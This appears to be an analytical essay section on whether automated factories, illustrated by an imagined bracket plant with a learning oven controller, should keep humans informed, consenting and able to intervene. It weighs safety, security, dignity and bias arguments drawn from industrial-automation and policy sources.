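Turner and colleagues wrote in their 2021 review that future factories will "initially still require humans in the loop", however autonomous production becomes. Their main reason is the variety of products. If a factory's product variants are known in advance, it can run lights-out and need people only when something breaks down. But customers want more bespoke goods and their tastes change quickly, so the most competitive factories will be the ones that can adapt. People adapt better than the AI and robots of 2021.

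Suppose the imagined plant makes 12 kinds of bracket. Engineers could teach the robot to make all 12 and then let it run unattended. If a customer wants a thirteenth kind by next week, someone has to design a gripper and work out how to cure the part. On this view, the plant needs people for as long as they can learn to make a new bracket faster than the machines can.

In *Designing Human-in-the-Loop Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gil, Albert and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion about machines in general. They call full autonomy a "utopia" in the short or medium term because environments, situations and legal constraints vary so much. In one of their examples, a car's software may struggle to classify a cyclist who has fallen at speed, but a driver would have little trouble.

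This is a good argument about present machines, but it depends on their weaknesses. The agents in the simulated factory have since found ways around faults that nobody had described to them, though not reliably. If such agents became reliable, the argument would no longer be a reason to keep people involved.

Turner and colleagues ask whether human involvement is "not just necessary, but a desirable end goal", and answer that it is. However, they mostly argue that it is necessary. They say that people will be needed for some time, propose that involvement should therefore be the goal, and point to the European Union's interest in human-centred manufacturing. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because something can be necessary for now without being worth keeping once it is no longer needed.

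The review's method also made the opposite conclusion unlikely. When the reviewers narrowed 868 papers to just over 100, they gave extra attention to those that could help them develop scenarios for human-mediated production. The review is therefore a useful guide to how people could take part in production, but weak evidence that they should always do so.

### Authority that doesn't depend on performance

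A stronger case for permanent human authority has to hold even if the machines are excellent. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report from a series of workshops on autonomous systems, offers several arguments for such a case. It says that the goal of autonomy should be to empower people, that only people and organisations bear legal and moral responsibility for a failure, and that operators would still need some kind of licence even if engineers could properly assure a system's safety. It adds that delegating essential decisions may erode people's judgement, and mentions the view that delegating some decisions is morally offensive in itself.

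The point about responsibility is convincing, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to be beside the oven. If the oven burned down at night with nobody there, a court could still hold the company liable, as it could if an ordinary boiler exploded. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue more precisely in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that only people are responsible for consequences and only people decide what authority to delegate to machines. This supports letting a manager or process engineer set the limits within which the learning controller may act, and withdraw that permission, but it doesn't require an operator to approve each temperature.

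Workers' dignity is another reason to limit autonomy, regardless of how well the machines perform. The European Commission's policy brief *Industry 5.0* (2021) calls for industry to be human-centred, sustainable and resilient, and includes respect for dignity in being human-centred. It says technology should adapt to workers rather than the reverse, and companies should involve workers closely in designing and introducing robots and AI. It adds that better working conditions must not come at the expense of privacy, autonomy or dignity, and that every worker must be able to get an explanation of an algorithmic decision and respond if it violates their dignity.

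These demands apply even if machines make no mistakes. Topcu and colleagues describe privacy as a person's right to control where their data are used, and a camera that times an operator's work with perfect accuracy does not give the operator that control. IndustriAll Europe, a trade union federation, accepts that Industry 5.0 could bring benefits but warns of more surveillance, and calls for stronger collective bargaining and for workers to take part in decisions.

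The dignity argument, though, covers only how a company should treat the workers it has, not how many it should have, so a factory with no workers would satisfy it. The Commission also worries that automation may weaken industry's role as an employer. That is a serious concern, but a government could respond to it with retraining or income support, so it doesn't show that a person should supervise the oven.

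Industry 5.0 is also still mostly a vision. It has made some progress in five years, but it doesn't give any worker a veto. The European Commission's *Industry 5.0* web page lists more than 350 members of a group set up to put the idea into practice, and in March 2026 the group saw a prototype of a tool that companies could use to assess themselves. The policy brief acknowledges that investing in Industry 5.0 could temporarily make European companies less competitive than rivals that don't.

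### Work that people should leave

By contrast, Wiese writes in *How autonomous are today's industrial systems?*, an article from the industrial automation company ABB, that the objective in both engineering and operations is to eliminate the need for human intervention by using more machine learning.

Full autonomy is most attractive where the work is dangerous, since a robot can't crush someone who never enters its cell. Maintenance accounted for more than half of the robot-related deaths that Layne found, so a robot that never needed people to fix it could save lives. Removing people can also allow better ways to make things. Turner and colleagues mention welding systems that need an atmosphere of inert gas, in which nobody could breathe. Even Bradshaw and colleagues, who consider full autonomy "barely possible", concede a good case for minimal human involvement in some manufacturing jobs.

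There is little evidence of how much harm this would avoid. The European Commission counted 3.3 million non-fatal workplace accidents and more than 3,500 fatal ones in the EU in 2017. It claims that companies could fairly easily automate dangerous tasks in the three sectors with the most accidents, and that this would radically reduce the accident rate. But this is a projection, and the accident counts don't show how many accidents automation would prevent or how many new ones it would cause. The fall in Ohio's injury claims doesn't show how many injuries robots prevented either, because those claims cover only people whom robots injured.

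Suppose an operator enters a robot's cell 100 times a year to pick up dropped trays, and a new robot can recover 90 of them by itself (illustrative figures). If each entry is as dangerous as before, the operator's risk falls by 90%. But the ten remaining entries are for cases the robot couldn't handle, and the operator now has less practice and may not know what the robot will try next. If each entry became ten times as dangerous, the total risk would be the same as before. Only measurement could show where a real plant would fall between these two results.

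Wiese's practical target is the equivalent of Level 3 on a US scale for cars, which he considers fair and achievable. At that level, the operator must be ready to take back control whenever the system signals. This halfway point is particularly uncomfortable because it gives people roughly the job Bainbridge thought they would do worst, after long periods with little to practise on. A company might therefore be right to aim for a robot cell that nobody enters, but still make the cell more dangerous while working towards that goal.

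The argument that human error justifies full autonomy also needs care. In the Siemens experiment, inspectors did worse than the AI alone when they saw only its score, but better when they also had a heatmap. Managers who saw only the first result would have blamed the inspectors for a problem that a better display fixed.

Even without operators, the people who design, program and maintain the machines can still make errors. An engineer who enters the wrong limit may spoil every load until someone notices, whereas an operator who misreads a recipe may spoil only one. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a "law of stretched systems", by which organisations use any improvement to work faster or harder. If the robot recovered dropped trays more quickly, the plant's managers might speed up the line and lose some of the safety they had gained.

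### Oversight in name only

In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen doubt that people now have the control that others argue about keeping or removing. They define the loop as the whole system, including its sensors, data, learned software and moving parts, and argue that no single person can understand and oversee all of it. Many systems also act too fast for anyone to challenge them, and remote supervision adds network delays and hides information. Leins and Kaspersen also share Bainbridge's concerns about inattention and fading skills.

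*On the Loop* (Fagan, 2022), published in the trade magazine Gear Technology, applies this to manufacturing. Much of its wording closely follows the earlier article, and it gives no factory cases, so the two are better counted as one argument rather than two. *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (Moniz, 2013) had already made the related point that, in production, people's capacity to intervene can shrink as the connections between people and machines become more numerous and complex.

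Leins and Kaspersen begin with a case that partly undermines their argument. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer, received warnings of a nuclear attack and correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. They stress that he had 30 minutes to decide, whereas automated systems now act in milliseconds. But Petrov presumably didn't understand every part of the warning system either. He knew enough about its limits to doubt it, and had enough time and authority to act on that doubt.

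The operator at the oven can't inspect the learning controller's model but can see scorched brackets and stop the next load. Probably nobody understands every part of a large conventional factory either. Oversight becomes nominal when the overseer lacks time, evidence or authority, and a plant can check whether its overseers have all three.

Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* gives the example of an AI system that runs overnight and leaves a long queue of recommendations for a person to approve. As with the oven's 30 proposals an hour, the approvals create a bottleneck and can become a formality.

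The article proposes giving a system authority in stages, separately for each class of decision. The system would lose that authority automatically if the data or conditions changed, and a named person would remain responsible for each class. In the bracket plant, the controller might be given authority to lower the temperature but not to lengthen the cure.

Leins and Kaspersen address much the same problem as Manufacturing Today but recommend nearly the opposite. They would first ask whether autonomy suits the job, then involve experts from several fields throughout the system's design and use. Manufacturing Today would let machines do more of the routine work. It quotes people at Microsoft, UiPath and other companies that sell industrial software or AI, and gives no results from plants that tried its approach. Both articles make a good case against approvals that nobody has time to consider,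 but neither settles whether a plant should respond with less autonomy or fewer approvals.

### High automation with high control

The choice between people and machines may be less stark than it looks. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that good design can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer gains authority as the person loses it. Shneiderman treats automation and control as two separate dimensions, which for the oven gives four combinations:

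| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation | The oven has a fixed temperature and timer that the operator can't change | The operator chooses every temperature by hand |
| High automation | The controller changes the temperature without showing why, and the operator can't hold or reverse it | The controller chooses within limits and shows its next change, and the operator can hold a value, narrow the limits or stop the oven |

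*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. A plant can automate too much and leave people without control, or insist on so much human control that it loses the benefits of automation. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader reacted, which would make the traders' authority meaningless.

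For ordinary temperature changes, Shneiderman's claim holds up well in the bracket plant. The operator doesn't lose any useful control when the software calculates a good temperature, as long as they can see the change coming and keep the old value. They may even gain some control, because a forecast of the next few loads lets them act before the brackets are spoiled.

The claim fails for the faster cooling fault, which leaves no time for anyone to approve opening the vents. People can control that action only in advance, by deciding when the trip should open the vents. Shneiderman's framework allows for such situations, which need full computer control. High automation and high human control can therefore coexist in the plant as a whole, but not in every action.

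A plant can also lose the best combination without changing any equipment. After five years, the hold button may still work, but the operator may have forgotten how to run the oven after pressing it. A plant that wants high control should probably count regular practice as part of the cost of automation.

Bradshaw and colleagues clarify the goal of full autonomy by distinguishing a machine's self-sufficiency, which is its ability to take care of itself, from its self-directedness, which is its freedom from outside control. Giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify is over-trust. For example, it would be over-trust to let the learning controller choose temperatures for a resin it has never encountered. The opposite mistake is under-reliance. Because failure would have been so expensive, NASA had a large team of engineers closely direct its early Mars rovers, and didn't fully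 use what the rovers could do.

Full autonomy combines two goals that a company can pursue separately: building machines that don't need human help and removing people's power to intervene. A robot that can recover every dropped tray is worth building even if the operator can still stop it. Greater ability alone doesn't justify taking that power away. The best argument for doing so is that people's overrides cause more harm than they prevent, which may be true of only some decisions in a plant.

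### Which reasons support which powers

Mo and colleagues didn't match their three reasons to the three powers, but the evidence suggests roughly this match:

| Reason | Being informed | Consenting | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Strong support, especially for people who set limits or enter the cell | Support for approving new limits and materials, but little for approving every action | Strong support when a fault is slow enough for a person to act |
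| Security | Strong support for evidence from outside the network | Support for a second person's approval before anyone changes limits or programs | Strong support for a wired stop and manual operation |
| Bias | Strong support for error rates by group | Support for agreement by the workers a system judges | Support for changing the system, but little for reviewing one case at a time |

If machines could handle even unforeseen faults better than a competent operator, most of the safety reasons for people to monitor them and take over would no longer apply, nor would the reasons for people to approve changes. Technicians would still need to lock out a robot's power before entering its work area, unless the robot no longer required anyone to go in. Workers would also still have a claim to a say in the remaining risk, however small, because someone else would have chosen it for them.

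Much of the security case would remain, because ordinary reliability doesn't protect against an intruder. A PLC that carries out every command perfectly will also carry out a false one. Topcu and colleagues define a secure system as one that behaves as designed even under attack, and in 2020 they thought attackers still had the advantage. Engineers can test an oven for faults such as worn fans, which don't adapt to the test, but attackers look for whatever the engineers left out. The plant should therefore keep its independent thermometer and wired switch longer than it keeps an operator watching the screen. Security justifies having a few people who can investigate and run the plant by hand more than it justifies constant supervision.

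The need for people to check for bias depends largely on what "reliable" means. If the camera classified every bracket correctly, it would be fair to both suppliers, and audits would only need to confirm that it still worked. If it were only very accurate, someone would still have to decide how to divide its mistakes between the suppliers. Even perfect measurement wouldn't make every rule about workers fair, as the limit on idle time in warehouses shows. A pregnant worker would still need to know the rule, have some say in it and be able to challenge the result.

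The three reasons give consent the weakest support. Safety and security mostly justify approval by someone competent to check a change, who need not be the person bearing the risk. The case for asking the people affected rests more on privacy, dignity and fairness, which Mo and colleagues cover only by saying that the three powers make a system ethical. A plant that adopted their argument as written could reasonably stop asking its operators to approve temperatures once the controller had proved reliable, but that reliability would not justify installing the timing camera without asking them.
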